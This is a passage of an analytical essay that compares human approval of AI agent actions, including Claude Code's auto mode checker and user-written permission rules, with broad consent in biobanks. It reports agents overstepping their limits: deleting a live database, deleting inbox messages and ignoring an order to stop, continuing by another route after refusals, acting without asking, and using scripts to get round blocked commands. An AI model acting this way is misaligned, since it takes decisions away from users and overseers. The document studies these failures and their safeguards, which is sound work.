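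Some developers who stop reading prompts may be watching the agent in another way. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new Claude Code users let about 20% of their sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users do so more often. Wu and colleagues add that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, and 57% of their own respondents watched its output and stepped in when needed. Watching the output may work better than approving each step when a task is drifting off course, but it does not help when a command destroys files in a fraction of a second.

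### Prompts that show a command but not its effect

A developer who reads every prompt may still be unable to tell what a command will do. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. In 31 of the reports, an uninformative approval prompt contributed to the problem. In 80, users had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically. The reports cannot show how common either problem is, because people seldom post about sessions in which nothing goes wrong.

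One of their examples concerns a trivial request to OpenAI's Codex, to replace one word with another in a single file. The prompt displayed a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The script changed one line, but the user had to work that out from the code. Short commands can be even harder to judge. The command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions setup.py contains, and a user who relies on the prompt approves them without having seen them.

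Inattention and opacity are different problems. A less tired or more careful reviewer would have caught more of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, because the danger was visible in the text. But reading "python3 setup.py" closely doesn't reveal what the script does. To find out, the reviewer would have to open the file, and perhaps the files it refers to, for a command that will almost always turn out to be harmless.

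Zhong and colleagues propose asking the user for approval after a command's effects are known. Their experimental file system, YoloFS, lets the agent run its commands but keeps the resulting changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. The user makes that decision from a list of modified and deleted files. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage themselves. In the other 3, the changes were still awaiting the user's decision. When this approach works, the user doesn't have to foresee what a command will do. YoloFS cannot undo the disclosure of a secret, so it still asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files.

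### From the user's approval to an automated check

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in ordinary use. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session on the severity of any harm, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

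The comparison agrees with the tester study, but selection makes it weaker evidence. The percentages describe only flagged sessions, so they do not give the rate of harm in all sessions. If a blocked command is enough to get a session flagged, auto mode's flagged sessions will include many in which nothing bad happened, which will lower its percentage. Users also chose their own modes, and Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves, so manual sessions may have involved live databases more often. However, auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which leaves more time for something to go wrong and so biases the comparison in favour of manual approval.

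On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and it has since extended this default to interactive sessions on every plan. In auto mode, read-only actions and most edits inside the project folder go ahead without review. A second model reviews most other actions. It first makes a quick decision that leans towards blocking, then reasons at more length about only the actions it flagged. In Anthropic's evaluation, the quick stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of real overreach. Adding the slower stage cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% but raised the share of overreach let through to 17%.

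The checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent could not argue the checker into a bad decision. A human approver who relies on the agent's description of a command does not have this protection.

People still decide some cases. If the check blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A user can also look through recently blocked actions and allow one. For changes to live infrastructure, Anthropic still recommends that users carefully review the actions themselves, and says auto mode is no substitute for that.

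This leaves people with fewer prompts, a larger share of which should be dangerous. That ought to help with fatigue, but only if the right prompts remain. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tests this in a simulation of ten-task sessions in which every prompt makes the simulated user more likely to approve the next. When the agent asked only about payment amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from effects that no longer triggered a prompt. The simulation assumes how strong the fatigue is, so the result illustrates a trade-off and does not predict what real users would do. It is also unknown how well people judge the cases that auto mode hands back to them. The tester study placed its dangerous command among routine requests, and people may look more closely at a prompt that follows three blocks.

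### What authorises a command that nobody approved

In auto mode, permission for a command has to come from something the user did earlier, possibly choosing the mode. A user who reads about auto mode and selects it has agreed to let a model review the agent's actions, but one who starts in auto mode by default may have only skipped past a notice that appears once, at the top of a terminal session. That second user is more like the patients in Vanderbilt's opt-out biobank, most of whom did not know it existed.

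The original request already gives permission for the steps it names, so when a user asks an agent to run the tests, a further click to approve that command adds nothing. The difficulty is with steps the agent chooses itself. In one case from Anthropic's records, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a project. The agent began deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. The check treats such steps as unauthorised unless the user has said otherwise.

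Anthropic has given the check fairly strict rules about when a user's permission clears a block. Telling Claude "you can force-push", which means overwriting the shared history of a project, is not enough, because the user must also name the branch. Permission for one destructive action does not extend to the next unless the user grants it as a standing permission. These rules resemble specific consent. Similarly, if the user writes "don't push", the check blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, even if the agent concludes that the reason for it has passed. However, the check finds the restriction by rereading the conversation, and Claude Code shortens long conversations to save space. If the message is lost, the check can no longer find the restriction, even though the user never lifted it.

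A refusal can also cover less than the user intends. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a user who had refused several of Codex's requests, after which Codex stopped asking and carried on by another route. The user could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Someone who forbids an agent to open a password file may want to block access to that file only, or any action that needs the password, and a "deny" button does not distinguish the two.

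In most of the cases Anthropic examined where the automated check let a dangerous command through, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's words as authorisation. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), the check accepted this as permission for a force-push. Anthropic writes that the check "finds approval-shaped evidence" without establishing that this evidence covers the action's full effects.

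Users could have given that permission at a prompt if they had read it and understood what a force-push would do. Such users lose something under auto mode, since it allows some actions they would knowingly have refused. But many of the approvals it replaces came from people who did not read the command or could not interpret it. Those who thought the command was harmless may not have authorised what it did. On the intermediate view described earlier, people who knew they were not reading and preferred to take the risk have a better claim to have given valid consent, even though their approval did not make the command safer.

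## Broad consent to research not yet designed

An instruction such as "clean up old branches" gives an agent a goal and leaves it to choose the steps. Biobank donors give similarly open-ended permission when they agree to research that nobody has designed yet. Bioethicists have disagreed for more than two decades about whether this can be informed consent. Much of the dispute is about what people must know before they can hand later decisions to someone else.

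### From one study to many

Before the 1990s, researchers normally asked for consent to one study at a time. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains that biobanks found this hard to sustain because a biobank may supply dozens or hundreds of new projects a year and keep its samples for decades.

Under specific consent, a biobank with, say, 100,000 donors and 50 new studies a year would have to send five million requests a year. Many would go unanswered, and people who reply probably differ from those who don't, for example in age or health, so a study limited to those who replied could give a misleading result. In a dementia biobank, some donors will also have lost the capacity to consent by the time a new study begins.

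Most biobanks therefore adopted some version of broad consent, which donors give once, when they enrol.

### What biobanks must disclose

The World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei, last revised in 2016, requires specific consent when researchers collect data for a particular project. If a biobank collects material for "multiple and indefinite uses", consent is valid only if the biobank has adequately informed donors about such things as its purpose, the risks, who may have access, how it protects privacy, any commercial use and how it is governed. It must also warn donors that they cannot withdraw their samples once the samples are non-identifiable.

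None of these items describes a study. Instead, an independent ethics committee has to approve each use and check whether the original consent is sufficient for it. This text still stands but is being revised. Speakers at the World Medical Association's *Fourth Open Expert Meeting on the Revision of the WMA Declaration* (2026) were due to discuss what makes consent an acceptable basis for using health data, and what other safeguards might protect people.

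In the United States, the 2018 revision of the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with people, introduced broad consent as an option for storing identifiable samples and data and reusing them in research. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), the consent form must give a general description of the research, detailed enough that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the studies later carried out. It must also state what kinds of institution might use the material and for how long, though the period can be indefinite. Unless donors will receive details of individual studies, the form must state that they will not, and that they might have refused some of those studies.

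That last statement is unusually candid. Donors who read it and sign anyway know that they may be permitting research they would have turned down. On the intermediate view described earlier, that knowledge could make their consent valid.

Some US institutions avoid broad consent. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent* guidance says the university does not plan to use it, partly because researchers would need a sophisticated tracking system. They would presumably have to track refusals, because once someone has refused broad consent, an ethics board cannot waive consent for research on that person's identifiable material. This rule respects refusals, but it also gives institutions a reason not to ask. Researchers who never ask don't face the restriction, and they may also remove the identifiers and use the samples without asking.

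Consent under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) must normally be specific. Recital 33, a non-binding passage that helps interpret the regulation's articles, allows people to consent to "certain areas of scientific research" because researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data. The research must meet recognised ethical standards. The European Data Protection Board, which issues guidance on the regulation, has said that this kind of consent cannot be stretched to cover all unspecified future research. A donor could agree to research on heart disease, for example, but a form covering research of any kind would probably not be valid. A biobank may also handle personal data on legal grounds other than consent.

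### The case for leaving later choices to others

The philosopher Mark Sheehan gave a well-known defence of broad consent in *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011). His argument starts from the observation that people sometimes choose what will happen and sometimes choose who will decide. For example, a diner who has never eaten Ethiopian food may ask a friend to order for both of them. The diner doesn't know which dishes will arrive, but knows that the friend is familiar with the food and has heard about the diner's peanut allergy.

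The information a person needs depends on what they are choosing. A diner who lets someone else order needs to know about that person rather than what is in each dish. Similarly, donors who let a biobank and its committee select the studies need to know who will decide, what they are trying to achieve and what rules bind them. A biobank can explain all of this on the day it takes the sample. On this argument, broad consent can meet the ordinary standard of informed consent, and a ban on it would override a decision donors are entitled to make.

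The restaurant comparison makes the biobank look better than it should in some respects. The friend knows the diner, the menu already exists, and the diner can leave a dish uneaten. A biobank's committee has never met most donors, and in 20 years it may be considering kinds of research that nobody can describe today. These differences don't refute the argument, because people also hand over decisions for long periods when they appoint a trustee. But they make it more important to set limits and let donors withdraw.

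The Swedish ethicist Gert Helgesson, in *In Defense of Broad Consent*, also argues that donors do not need the details of every study. If a donor wants to support medical research and does not mind whether a project concerns asthma or arthritis, a description of each project would give her no new reason to agree or refuse, so she can decide well without it. In 2006, Mats Hansson and four colleagues, including Helgesson, set conditions for broad consent in *The Lancet Oncology*. The biobank must handle personal information safely, donors must be able to withdraw, and an ethics board must approve new studies. Under those conditions, they argued, allowing broad consent shows more concern for autonomy than prohibiting it.

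This defence works well for donors who don't mind which studies they contribute to, but less well for a donor who would object to one study in fifty. A biobank cannot tell from a signed consent form which kind of donor it has.

### The case for calling it permission

The central objection, which Mikkelsen and colleagues attribute to Bjørn Hofmann among others, is that informed consent requires knowing how researchers will use the samples, which nobody knows at enrolment. The Icelandic philosopher Vilhjálmur Árnason made a similar argument in 2004 about a planned national database of health records. Árnason argued that consent becomes less informed as it becomes more general, so it is misleading to call consent to unspecified research informed. He preferred to call it an authorisation.

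Timothy Caulfield, a Canadian scholar of health law, has criticised attempts to justify blanket consent by citing the public value of research or surveys in which people seem comfortable with it. A practice can be useful and popular without meeting the legal standard for consent. In 2003, Caulfield and two colleagues proposed an "authorization model" for DNA databanks as an alternative to stretching that standard.

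Even if both sides would let the biobank use the samples, what they call the donor's permission may affect who is responsible for a bad study. A patient who gives informed consent to an operation has usually accepted the risks the surgeon described, but a donor who gives general permission has not considered the particular study, so the people who selected it should answer for that choice. The critics can therefore accept that broad consent makes later research permissible while denying that it makes the donor responsible for each study. This seems right. In the restaurant example, the diner's request does not excuse the friend who forgets the allergy and orders a dish with peanuts.

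The conditions in the *Lancet Oncology* paper do not answer the objection that donors are uninformed. Safe storage and ethics review make harm less likely, but they do not inform the donor. Sheehan's argument does answer the objection, though it shows only that broad consent can be informed. A donor who does not realise that other people will choose the studies has not decided to leave that choice to them.

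### Broad consent that is also deep

Mikkelsen and colleagues think both sides have judged broad consent against the wrong standard. Specific consent was developed for research in which a particular study might injure someone. In a biobank the main risk is a loss of privacy, which depends mostly on the biobank's security and its rules for sharing data. A donor would learn little about either from a form about one asthma study, but could learn about both from a broad consent form. On this reasoning, broad consent may inform donors better than specific consent about the risk that matters most.

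Donors may also find that they have contributed to research they consider wrong, and ordinary broad consent offers less protection against this. Suppose a donor supports cancer research but objects to cloning human tissue. If cloning later becomes important in cancer research, the biobank may supply the donor's sample for it because it has no record of the objection. Mikkelsen and colleagues use this example against tiered consent, which records the categories donors choose but not their reasons. Broad consent has the same problem unless the form excludes cloning.

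They propose making broad consent "deep". The form would state the values that guide the choice of research and list any areas the biobank excludes. Before each study, reviewers would check whether the consent covers it, separately from the usual questions about its ethics. The biobank would also update donors regularly, perhaps once a year, on results, newly approved studies and future plans. The consent would lapse if the updates stopped. These updates are meant to keep the right to withdraw usable by reminding donors that they have it.

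Donors would then have to know what the biobank is for, what it will not do and how it might expose their information. They would also have to know that reviewers will decide borderline cases without asking them, that they will receive updates and that they can withdraw. Many donors in the comprehension studies understood less than this. On Millum and Bromwich's minimal view, though, donors mainly need to understand what the permission covers, and a short list of excluded areas could make that clearer than a general phrase such as "health research".

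Mikkelsen and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal has drawbacks. A fixed scope will block some later studies that donors would have accepted if asked, and reviewers will sometimes approve a study that a particular donor would reject. Donors may also tire of newsletters. Mikkelsen and colleagues reply that people can ignore a newsletter without consequence, whereas a request for consent requires a decision. But newsletters give little protection to a donor who ignores them all. The paper makes an ethical argument and does not test the proposal in a biobank, so it offers no evidence on how many donors would read the newsletters or act on them.

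### The Havasupai samples

Many of the Havasupai, a small tribe living in the Grand Canyon, had diabetes. Between 1990 and 1994, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from tribe members, who understood that the project concerned diabetes. English was a second language for many of them, and the form that roughly 100 of them signed described a much wider purpose, to "study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", as Amy Harmon reported in *The New York Times* in 2010.

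Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe, learned of this research in 2003 after attending a doctoral student's presentation at the university. The migration research contradicted the tribe's belief that its people originated in the canyon, and members feared that the work on inbreeding and mental illness would stigmatise them.

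The tribe and some of its members sued. A trial court dismissed the claims on procedural grounds, and an appeals court revived them in 2008. In 2010, the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members of the tribe and return the remaining samples. Therese Markow, the geneticist responsible for the research, maintained that she had permission for wider genetic studies. The case was settled, so no court decided whether she had it.

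The answer depends partly on whether the agreement was what the donors understood or what the form described:

| Use of the samples | If the agreement covered diabetes | If it covered "behavioral/medical disorders" |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Within scope | Within scope |
| Schizophrenia | Outside | Within scope |
| Inbreeding | Outside | Doubtful |
| Ancient migration | Outside | Outside |

The migration research exceeded the consent on either reading, because a people's geographical origin is not the cause of a disorder. An independent reviewer could have caught this problem by comparing the proposal with the consent form.

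The form's broad wording contributed more to the dispute over schizophrenia research. The wording covers that research, but donors who thought they were joining a diabetes project understood the permission differently from the researchers, so their consent to it may not have been valid. John Martin, the anthropologist who had arranged the project, reportedly told Markow beforehand that the tribe would probably not be interested in schizophrenia research. The broad wording let the project go ahead without settling whether the tribe wanted that research. If the form had named schizophrenia, the disagreement might have come out before anyone gave blood.

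The case is therefore weak evidence against broad consent itself. A biobank that listed the research topics it excluded, checked each study against its scope and sent donors regular news would probably have avoided much of the dispute, or at least brought it to light sooner. But the donors' consent could not have covered members of the tribe who had never given blood, and research into the tribe's origins concerned them too. The invoice disclosure similarly affected suppliers who had never dealt with the agent. The World Medical Association addresses this problem by requiring biobanks to protect the interests of the communities concerned as well as those of donors.

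### Health records that do not exist yet

Many biobanks also ask for access to donors' future health records, so besides not knowing what studies will be done, donors don't know what information they will be sharing. A healthy student may see little risk in opening a record that contains vaccinations and a broken wrist. Twenty years later, the same record may include a psychiatric admission, treatment for addiction or violence at home. Even if she fully understood the biobank when she consented, she may have had no idea that she would be revealing these things.

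Sheehan's argument helps less here. A donor can leave the choice of studies to a committee because the committee will make that choice, but nobody chooses which illnesses will appear in the donor's record. Unless the biobank limits what it collects, sensitive entries will reach the biobank without any further decision.

US rules do little to restrict this. The Common Rule permits indefinite storage and use, and the health privacy rules allow research authorisations with no expiry date. In the EU, permits under the new European Health Data Space regulation can give researchers access to electronic health data for up to ten years, with a possible ten-year extension. These permits limit researchers' access but do not set an end date for the donor's original consent. Consent in Europe may last as long as 30 years, according to *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*,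 and laws and research practices can change radically in that time.

Some bioethicists propose that US law should allow access to new records only for a fixed period, such as five years, after which the biobank would need fresh consent. If the biobank could not find a donor, researchers would keep the sample and the older records and lose only the later entries. The loss would be more serious for studies that follow people into old age, because the missing entries may cover the illnesses researchers most want to study. A fixed period still seems reasonable for identifiable records, since donors who have forgotten their consent cannot withdraw it.

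### What consent forms leave out

The disclosure rules help only if consent forms follow them. *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms* (Anek, Dukaew and colleagues, 2026) checked 54 forms for 15 elements drawn from the revised Common Rule and an international set of ethical guidelines. The forms came from international clinical trials with a site at Chiang Mai University in Thailand, and the university's research ethics committee had approved all of them between 2019 and 2024.

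Most elements appeared in more than 90% of the forms. For example, 53 of the 54 fully explained that taking part was voluntary. But 35 apparently omitted or only partly explained what broad consent means. The audit defined this element as telling donors that they will not learn the details of later studies. The explanation took up 0.6% of the text on average, or about 13 words in an English form of average length, compared with 19.1% for consent documentation. Nine forms did not specify what type of future research the samples might support.

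These omissions matter more than their share of the text suggests. If a form does not explain that other people will choose studies without reporting back, the donor may not know that she is handing over a choice. If it also does not describe the research, an ethics committee has little to compare a later proposal with. The audit covered only written forms from one institution, and staff may have filled some gaps in conversation. But a committee checking a new study years later would have the form and probably no record of what staff told the donor.

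### What an open-ended approval has to fix

An open-ended approval can authorise a later action only if somebody can tell whether the action falls within it. The approval must therefore state its purpose, the limits on how to pursue that purpose, and any excluded uses that the purpose might seem to allow. The approver must also be able to withdraw the approval, because the situation or their wishes may change.

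Consider an invented instruction to an AI agent: "Sort out my travel for the conference." It might compare with a well-designed broad consent as follows:

| | Broad consent | The travel instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Research on heart disease | Getting the user to the conference |
| Limits | Approved researchers, for a stated period | No budget and no end date |
| Excluded uses | No tissue cloning | Nothing about sharing a passport number or cancelling other bookings |
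| Exit | Withdrawal from future studies | The user can stop the agent, but may be unable to recover money or data |

An agent that compares flights is acting within the user's instruction, but the purpose alone does not settle whether the agent may buy a non-refundable ticket or move a medical appointment that clashes with the flight. Software settings may supply some of the missing limits, as they do in most of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined. But a setting that lets the agent use the calendar does not show that the user agreed to move the appointment.

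Users usually leave out exclusions because they have not thought of them, and they cannot list every unwanted step in advance. Donors have the same difficulty, so biobanks need someone to compare each new study with the consent. The Declaration of Taipei gives that job to an independent committee. The agent that carries out an ordinary instruction also decides how far the instruction extends, unless the system has a separate check or asks the user. The Arizona researchers who reused the Havasupai samples were in much the same position.

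## Permission rules set before an AI agent acts

Before an agent starts work, users can write rules for some classes of action instead of leaving the agent to decide when to ask for approval. An "allow" rule lets every action in a class run without a prompt, a "never" rule blocks them all, and an "ask" rule makes the system stop and ask the user about each one.

A user who chooses "allow" for spending is much like a donor who gives a biobank broad consent, since nobody yet knows what the agent will try to buy. "Never" also settles the question in advance, and resembles a biobank's list of excluded uses. "Ask" is closer to specific consent, because the user sees each action before deciding.

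In principle, rules should relieve tired developers who answer hundreds of prompts, because the user decides once, before the work begins, and can base the rules on consequences rather than commands. Ting Yan tested this idea in August 2026.

### Three ways to supervise the same day

For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan recruited US residents who did not work in the software industry and paid them $10 each. The analysis covered 113 people. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions involving email, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of these, such as booking an airport ride for $35. The other 7 were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions to help with a budget, and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Every prompt described the action in plain words,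 including the amount, data or recipient.

The first group approved or refused each action. For the second group, a model had screened every action beforehand and either let it run or passed it to the person. The model passed 10 actions to the person, including all 7 overreach actions, and blocked none itself, which made the design weaker than Claude Code's auto mode. The third group wrote one rule each for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five required actions, such as searching the inbox, fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

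| | Approved each action | Automated review | Wrote own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

After statistical adjustment, people who wrote rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who approved each action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Every group allowed most required actions, so the other two groups did not do better simply by refusing everything.

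Writing rules reduced the number of prompts but did not reliably save time in such a short session. Participants who wrote rules felt no less in control than the others. Yan preregistered the comparison of the three designs but not the analysis of how people used their rules, so that analysis is exploratory.

### Most of the rules postponed the decision

The 35 rule-writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Sixteen rule-writers chose "ask" for all four categories.

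The users faced 245 overreach actions in total. Their "never" rules blocked 31 and their "allow" rules let 15 run. The other 199 triggered prompts, and users approved 133 of them. So 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead had the user's approval at the time.

One reason to choose "ask" is that a single category can contain both wanted and unwanted actions. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked both the unwanted lounge pass and the wanted airport ride. The "never" rules blocked 11 required actions as well as the 31 overreach actions. *PrivacySIM* (2026) summarises a similar finding by Yuhao Wu and colleagues, who are not the team that surveyed developers. They had 203 Americans choose permissions for an imagined assistant in the year 2049. Participants were often willing to share a piece of data, such as their location, with one app but not another, and they all gave the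 same answer to only a few requests.

Mixed categories cannot be the whole explanation, because every private-information action in Yan's simulated day was overreach. Choosing "never" for this category would have blocked no legitimate actions, yet 23 of 35 people chose "ask" and 2 chose "allow". If all 35 had chosen "never", they would have stopped 36 more overreach actions, raising the group's blocking rate from 39.6% to 54.3%. But they could not have known this when they wrote the rule, and a person who can't foresee the cases has some reason to keep the decision open.

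People also hesitated to commit even when their views seemed clear. Before the simulated day, everyone judged two examples from each category. In 22 cases, a rule-writer answered "never" or "do it automatically" to both examples, but wrote the matching rule in only 11 of them.

### Why rule-writers approved more readily

People who wrote rules approved a larger share of the prompts for each of the seven overreach actions. Some difference is expected, because those who strongly objected to an action could write a "never" rule and avoid the prompt, so the remaining prompts went to more willing people.

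This can't account for the whole gap. Even if the rule-writers had refused all 46 overreach actions that their rules handled automatically, they would still have approved 133 of 245, or 54.3%, compared with 40.3% in the group that reviewed each action individually.

Fatigue is also an unlikely explanation, since the rule-writers saw fewer prompts than that group. The mix of prompts does not explain much either. People with automated review saw about as many prompts as the rule-writers, and 7 of their 10 prompts concerned overreach, but they approved only 46.1% of the overreach prompts.

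Writing rules may have made people feel they had already taken precautions, so that a prompt seemed like a formality. Choosing "ask" may also have led them to think of such actions as acceptable in the right circumstances. Some changed their minds. Rule-writers approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that came back to them after they had said the assistant should never do such a thing. The study did not collect people's reasons, and the three designs differed in several ways at once, so it cannot identify the cause.

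The groups may also have differed from the start. Yan first assigned people to the designs at random, but later recruited more people for the rule-writing group alone because it was small. Nineteen of its 35 members came from this second round. Excluding them widens the gap with the group that approved each action from 20.1 to 25.0 points, so the late recruits did not create the gap. But that leaves 16 randomly assigned rule-writers, against 34 and 44 people in the other groups, and random assignment with equal odds would rarely produce such uneven numbers. If more people gave up while writing rules, those who finished may have been unusual in ways that affected their approvals.

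### What an approval of each action was worth

In the group that approved each action, people said yes to 40.3% of the overreach actions and 94.1% of the required ones. Treating overreach as the harmful category gives:

likelihood ratio = 0.403 / 0.941 ≈ 0.43

In the invented example with 10 harmful actions in 1,000, an approval of this quality would lower the probability of harm from 1% to about 0.43%. The testers' approvals in Anthropic's study were much less informative, with a ratio of about 0.89. The plain descriptions and the short session probably helped this group. The assistant also overstepped in 7 of 18 actions, far more often than a useful product would, which gave people good reason to stay alert. Because overreach was so common, it still made up about 21% of the actions this group approved.

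The corresponding ratio for the rule-writing design as a whole is at least 0.60, because its users or their rules let through 60.4% of the overreach and at most 100% of the required actions.

### Rules that allow almost anything

Claude Code users often approve shell commands in advance, using very broad rules. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without a prompt. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed every command that starts a program such as Python. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether these two figures are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. About 48% of all active users have a rule this broad in the first case, and about 24% in the second.

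A rule that lets an agent run any Python script without approval can be almost as broad as a rule that allows everything. An agent that needs approval for a deletion command could write a two-line Python script that does the same thing and run it without asking. Auto mode suspends such rules because they would let commands skip the automated check, and they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

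These figures don't show that developers are more reckless than Yan's participants, because they count only rules that allow something. A developer who wants to be asked can stay in Manual mode without writing any rule, whereas Yan's participants had to choose one of three answers for every category, with none preselected. Many practitioners also report firm limits. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% refused to give blanket permission and preferred a request each time, while 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But the 24 approvals in Yan's study that contradicted an earlier "never" suggest that such limits may not hold unless the user turns them into rules.

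### When an earlier rule authorises a later act

An "ask" rule authorises nothing by itself, so permission has to come from the later click. In Yan's experiment, that click was often fairly good consent. Someone who approved the lounge pass knew what the assistant would buy and what it would cost.

The main result is harder to interpret because Yan counted an action as overreach if the original task did not require it, and users are entitled to extend their own task. A person who approves a $12 insurance policy may have decided that it is a good idea. The airport call was hardly controversial, since 88% of the people asked about each action approved it. Without the call, the approval rates are about 32% for that group and 61% for the people who wrote rules, so the gap remains. The experiment shows that writing rules did little to keep the assistant within its original task, but it does not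 show how many of the approvals people would have regretted.

An "allow" rule lets the agent act without asking again, so the user's permission must come from the rule itself. If the defence of broad consent applies here, the rule can give that permission, provided the user knows what kind of action it covers and that the agent will choose the specific actions. A developer who allows Python commands to run some tests may not meet this condition. If the agent then uses a Python script to delete a folder, the text of the rule covers the deletion, but the developer has probably not consented to it.

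Users turn off permission checks altogether from the start in 25% of interactive sessions. A developer who does this may have given clearer consent than one who makes an apparently more careful choice, because the setting's name, "bypass permissions", makes its reach hard to miss. That consent can therefore have more normative weight, even though the choice is more dangerous.

A rule may also permit an action that the user never asked for. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. If a user allows spending and then asks for an airport ride, the agent can clearly pay the fare without asking. The rule covers a lounge pass the user didn't request only if the user meant to allow purchases in general, not just purchases the task needs. The wider reading is plausible for Yan's participants, who had just judged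 an example in which an assistant bought an optional pass unasked. Most people who click "don't ask again" have seen no such example, so the narrower reading is the safer default.

An agent following a rule the user set earlier has the user's approval for an action if the user understood the rule to cover that kind of action and the action serves a task the user gave. If either condition fails, the rule is the reason the agent did not ask first, but it does not make the action the user's choice.

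### Whether the system follows the rule

Even a clear rule needs a way to determine which actions it covers. Yan built a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories by their names and descriptions. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. None of the tools had deliberately misleading descriptions, which would make sorting harder. The experiment with people used fixed categories, so these errors did not affect its results.

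A rule written as an instruction to the agent gives even less protection. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Wang and colleagues point out that many products rely on such instructions, which work only as long as the agent complies.

Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and found 12 that enforce permissions without relying on an AI model's judgement. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of these allow changes only between sessions. Another two update the rules from the user's individual decisions, but the user cannot prevent or reverse the update. Both rely on one decision holding for all later cases, which the study of the imagined assistant gives good reason to doubt.

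In Anthropic's Claude chatbot, users could set a permission to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". Under "Needs approval", Michael and Roesner saw Claude create an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to turn this off without revoking access to the tool. A draft does little harm, but a user who has chosen to be asked expects to make the decision, and Claude made it without telling them. The product may have changed since those tests.

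Rules also tend to grow more permissive over time. Wang and colleagues note that each click on "always allow" widens an agent's access, and that products have no principled way to narrow it again. They connect this kind of excess access with a July 2025 incident in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Its settings had allowed it to change live systems during a development task.

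Yan suggests that software could propose narrower rules, for example by offering to allow messages to one recipient after the user has approved several. The user would have to confirm the new rule, which is better than the software learning it without asking. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and not a settled preference. If a user has stopped reading the prompts, the software would be basing its proposed rule on approvals given without reading, and the user might well approve the rule without reading it too.

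### An agreed scope for the whole task

OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The October 2025 version required an agent and its user to share an understanding, before the agent acted, of which sub-goals it could pursue, what side effects were acceptable, and when it had to stop and ask. Side effects included spending money, taking time and accessing data.

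In one example, a user tells an assistant to book everything for a business trip to London. Before booking, the assistant proposes a total budget of $4,000, a hotel near Canary Wharf, use of the user's saved travel account and a 24-hour limit for completing the reservations. The user can accept or correct these terms, which include the budget and end date missing from the conference instruction discussed earlier.

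The agent then had to stay within the agreed scope, even if it believed going further would benefit the user. If it needed more freedom, it had to ask. Every scope needed a time limit, after which the agent would stop until the user confirmed a new one. Any other agents it enlisted had to follow the same terms. OpenAI also warned against scopes so narrow that users would get into the habit of confirming everything.

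An agreed scope has an advantage over Yan's four categories because it applies to a single task. A user can allow spending on one trip without deciding about spending in general. The platform can also check some terms automatically, such as a maximum cost. Other terms still require judgement, and the agent that drafts the scope will often also interpret it. The document described how OpenAI intended its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledged that they did not yet fully behave that way.

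In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar overall. The new version lets users explicitly override the previously fixed principle that the model should control its side effects. It also adds a statement that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. If a user had forbidden an agent to run a deletion command, writing a Python script to do the deletion would get round that restriction, even if a standing rule allowed Python.

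## Consent that donors can revise, and asking them again

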